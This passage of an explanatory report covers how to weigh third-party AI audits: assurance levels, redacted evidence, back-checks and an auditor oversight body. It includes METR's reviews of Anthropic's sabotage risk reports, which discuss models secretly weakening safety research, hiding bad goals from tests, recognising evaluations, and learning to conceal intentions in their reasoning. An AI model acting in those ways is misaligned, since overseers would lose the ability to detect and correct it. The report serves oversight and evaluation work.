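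| What the reader learns, in order | Probability the claim is false |
|---|---|
| A supports the claim | 2.7% |
| A's tests covered 80% of the ways the claim could be false | 6.7% |
| There is a 10% chance that A relied on a wrong statement by the developer | 8.1% |
| There is a 10% chance that the model has since changed too much | 9.3% |

None of the three problems would change the decision alone, but together they raise the probability above the 9.09% action threshold, so the decision-maker should delay despite the favourable verdict.

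### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so readers know how much the auditor could have found.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can find | What it can still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring faults in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company hides | Achievable already |
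| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence, selective use of test results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the areas sampled, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
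| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model it tested is the one in use. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company has to pay it. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control, with surprise inspections and hardware checks, and could help rival countries verify an agreement on AI.

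Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

In the running example, suppose an AAL-1 audit has A's error rates and moving to AAL-2 halves the false-assurance rate to 5%. The decision value would rise from 5.2 to 6.2. If one unit of loss is $1 million, AAL-2 would be worth up to $1 million more than AAL-1.

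But nobody has measured error rates at each level, and a team with months of access can still be bad at finding faults or have too much to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six METR researchers can't audit a leading developer. He expects them to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

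### Conclusions from evidence that readers can't see

At every level, some of the evidence stays private. Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering" when an auditor publishes a conclusion that depends on facts it doesn't publish, though he doesn't mean this as a criticism and expects to change the name. Those facts may come from the developer's internal documents, or they may be the auditor's own, such as test questions it hides so that nobody can train a model on them.

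A reader who can't see the evidence has to rely entirely on the auditor's accuracy. Suppose the reader thinks the auditor is equally likely to be as good as A or as lenient as C. If the auditor supports the claim, the probability that it is false is still 6.2%, compared with 2.7% if the reader knew the auditor was as good as A. If the evidence were public, other experts could look for mistakes in it.

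The problem is worst when the hidden facts are important. In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgment that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

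Readers of that study at least know that something important is missing. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that the two auditors could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. A reader therefore can't tell whether the summary lacks a serious finding because the auditors found none or because OpenAI removed it.

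Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Anyone entitled to the full report should read it before making a decision. Readers of a redacted version should check whether the auditor was free to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research has this freedom at OpenAI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

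METR was unusually open about what it saw when reviewing Anthropic's reports on sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as secretly weakening safety research or corrupting its successors' training data, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

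METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, and sample data from Anthropic's tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought, since such penalties could teach the model to hide them. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

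METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. One interview is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic had already got one answer wrong, apparently unintentionally.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals and recognise tests almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning that Anthropic could read. METR thought this unlikely, and doubted that a model with such limited abilities would pose a serious risk even if it did.

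An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. The number fell partly because Anthropic improved its report in response, so the published list understates how many issues METR found.

METR judged Anthropic's redactions by how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements. Anthropic had marked each redaction, and METR found them justified on balance. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how the models differed and how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR couldn't verify the computing estimates itself.

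METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that the model couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also criticised a survey that Anthropic used to show the limits of the model's abilities. Five of the 16 employees surveyed originally said that it was likely or already possible that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final count was zero. METR worried that they might have felt pressure to change them.

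Anthropic made five redactions this time. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for the company and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that part of one passage could have been published.

METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't exist before the release, so the review supports the original release less than it supports keeping the model available. The same is true of METR's later review of Anthropic's case about automated research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that report's conclusion because of evidence from after the release, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

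Anthropic could have vetoed the Opus 4.6 review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to give developers only the power to redact.

### What to conclude when the developer refuses access

An auditor that can't get the evidence it needs can either give its best guess or assume the worst and mark the developer down. Shlegeris points out that each choice has a drawback. If the auditor gives its best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by refusing access. If the auditor assumes the worst, its score is no longer a good estimate of risk, and the developer can tell people that the auditor doesn't know what is going on.

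AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website scoring AI companies on public information, had this problem with Google. According to Shlegeris, the site initially rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the site less credible as a result. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), a reader argued that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but said it was hard to judge a company's security with objective criteria based on public information.

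The July 2025 scorecard from AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind 5% for security, Anthropic 3% and the other five companies zero. The category measured preparation for future attacks by the world's most capable hacking organisations, so a low score didn't mean that Google's security was poor at the time. The 5% is also not the probability that Google could protect its models.

A best guess about a safety claim can sometimes take account of the developer's refusal to give the auditor access. Suppose half of developers with false claims would refuse, but only 10% of those with true claims would. If the prior probability that the claim is false is 20%, a refusal raises it to 56%. But if both kinds of developer are equally likely to refuse, perhaps because security details would help attackers, the probability stays at 20%. With a prior of 5%, it would likewise stay at 5%, and the decision-maker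 would release the model despite the refusal. A developer that expected a bad finding would then have good reason to keep the auditor out.

People who must act on the actual risk, such as an insurer setting a price or an official deciding whether to delay one release, need the auditor's best estimate of it. Public rankings meant to change companies' behaviour and regulators' standing rules should penalise secrecy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, with arbitration for disputes. An auditor can serve both purposes by publishing its best estimate of the risk and a separate grade for how much access the company gave.

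### Checking the auditor's work

After an audit, a second team can repeat part of it, as in Gujarat's back-checks. For an AI audit, the team could choose test results at random after the auditor has submitted its report, so that the auditor can't prepare those results more carefully than the rest. If 5% of the results are wrong, checking 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 45 has a 90% chance.

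The second team should do more than regrade the auditor's records, because regrading would reveal grading errors but not a failure to bring out the model's abilities. Rerunning the same tests could reveal faults in how the auditor ran them. To find out what the tests missed, the team has to design some of its own. For all of this, the auditor must keep detailed records and the developer must keep the tested version of the model available.

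Auditors could also publish predictions. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, and an auditor could do the same for its own findings. For example, it might give a 10% chance that outside testers will defeat a safeguard within six months. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If such events happen 10% of the time, an auditor who always says 10% will average 0.090, compared with 0.0925 for one who always says 5% and 0.100 for one who always says 20%.

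The differences between good forecasters are small, so it takes many predictions to tell them apart. Auditors should predict events that people can check within months, such as the results of a back-check or the next model's test scores. A prediction that there will be no catastrophe wouldn't help distinguish auditors, because it would nearly always come true whoever made it.

A record of incidents is most useful if it lists every claim the auditor judged, with the exact wording, model version and expiry date. It should also include harm, near misses and any evidence that a rejected claim was true. An incident that happens after a verdict has expired shouldn't count against the auditor. Suppose a buyer thinks an auditor is equally likely to be more like A or more like C. If one of the claims the auditor supported proves false, the odds become 4 to 1 that the auditor is more like C, because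 C gives four times as many false assurances as A.

### An overseer for auditors

Buyers can't easily do all this checking themselves, particularly when the evidence is private. The United States faced a similar problem with accountants, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body like it for AI. It would set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. The government would have final approval of the standards.

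Such a body could reduce the problem of private evidence by reading unredacted reports and inspecting the records behind them. It could also collect planted-flaw results and back-checks from many buyers, and so estimate auditors' error rates better than any one buyer could. Until it exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results.

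Oversight has not solved the problems of financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues note that conflicts of interest persisted after the reforms, and that auditors can concentrate on procedure and miss deeper problems. Many people also believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, although accountants promise much less. A body overseeing AI auditors could encourage the same focus on procedure if it mainly checked paperwork. It might also struggle to find inspectors who are expert enough to judge METR's work but have never worked with METR, its competitors or the developers. It should therefore test auditors on models with planted flaws as well as inspect their files.

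### When to replace an auditor

The case for replacing an auditor depends on who else is available. Suppose the alternative to A misjudges 15% of false claims and 15% of true ones, which gives it a decision value of 3.8 at a prior of 20%. If A's false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the buyer should switch once it estimates that A's false-assurance rate has risen above 17%, or somewhat higher if changing auditors is expensive. Buyers will rarely have such a precise estimate, but they can watch for these warning signs:

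- The auditor misses planted flaws that other auditors find.
- Back-checks repeatedly find errors that favour the same side.
- Another team can't repeat the tests from the auditor's records.
- The auditor stops explaining what access it had, or agrees not to tell readers about redactions.
- It has gained a large new tie, such as a consulting contract with the developer.
- It still uses tests that newer models recognise, and has found no other source of evidence.

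A single incident, correction or unpopular rejection is not usually enough reason to replace an auditor. The buyer should write down in advance what would be. Otherwise a developer could call any unwelcome verdict incompetent, and a regulator that had relied on a favourable verdict might ignore warning signs to avoid admitting a mistake.
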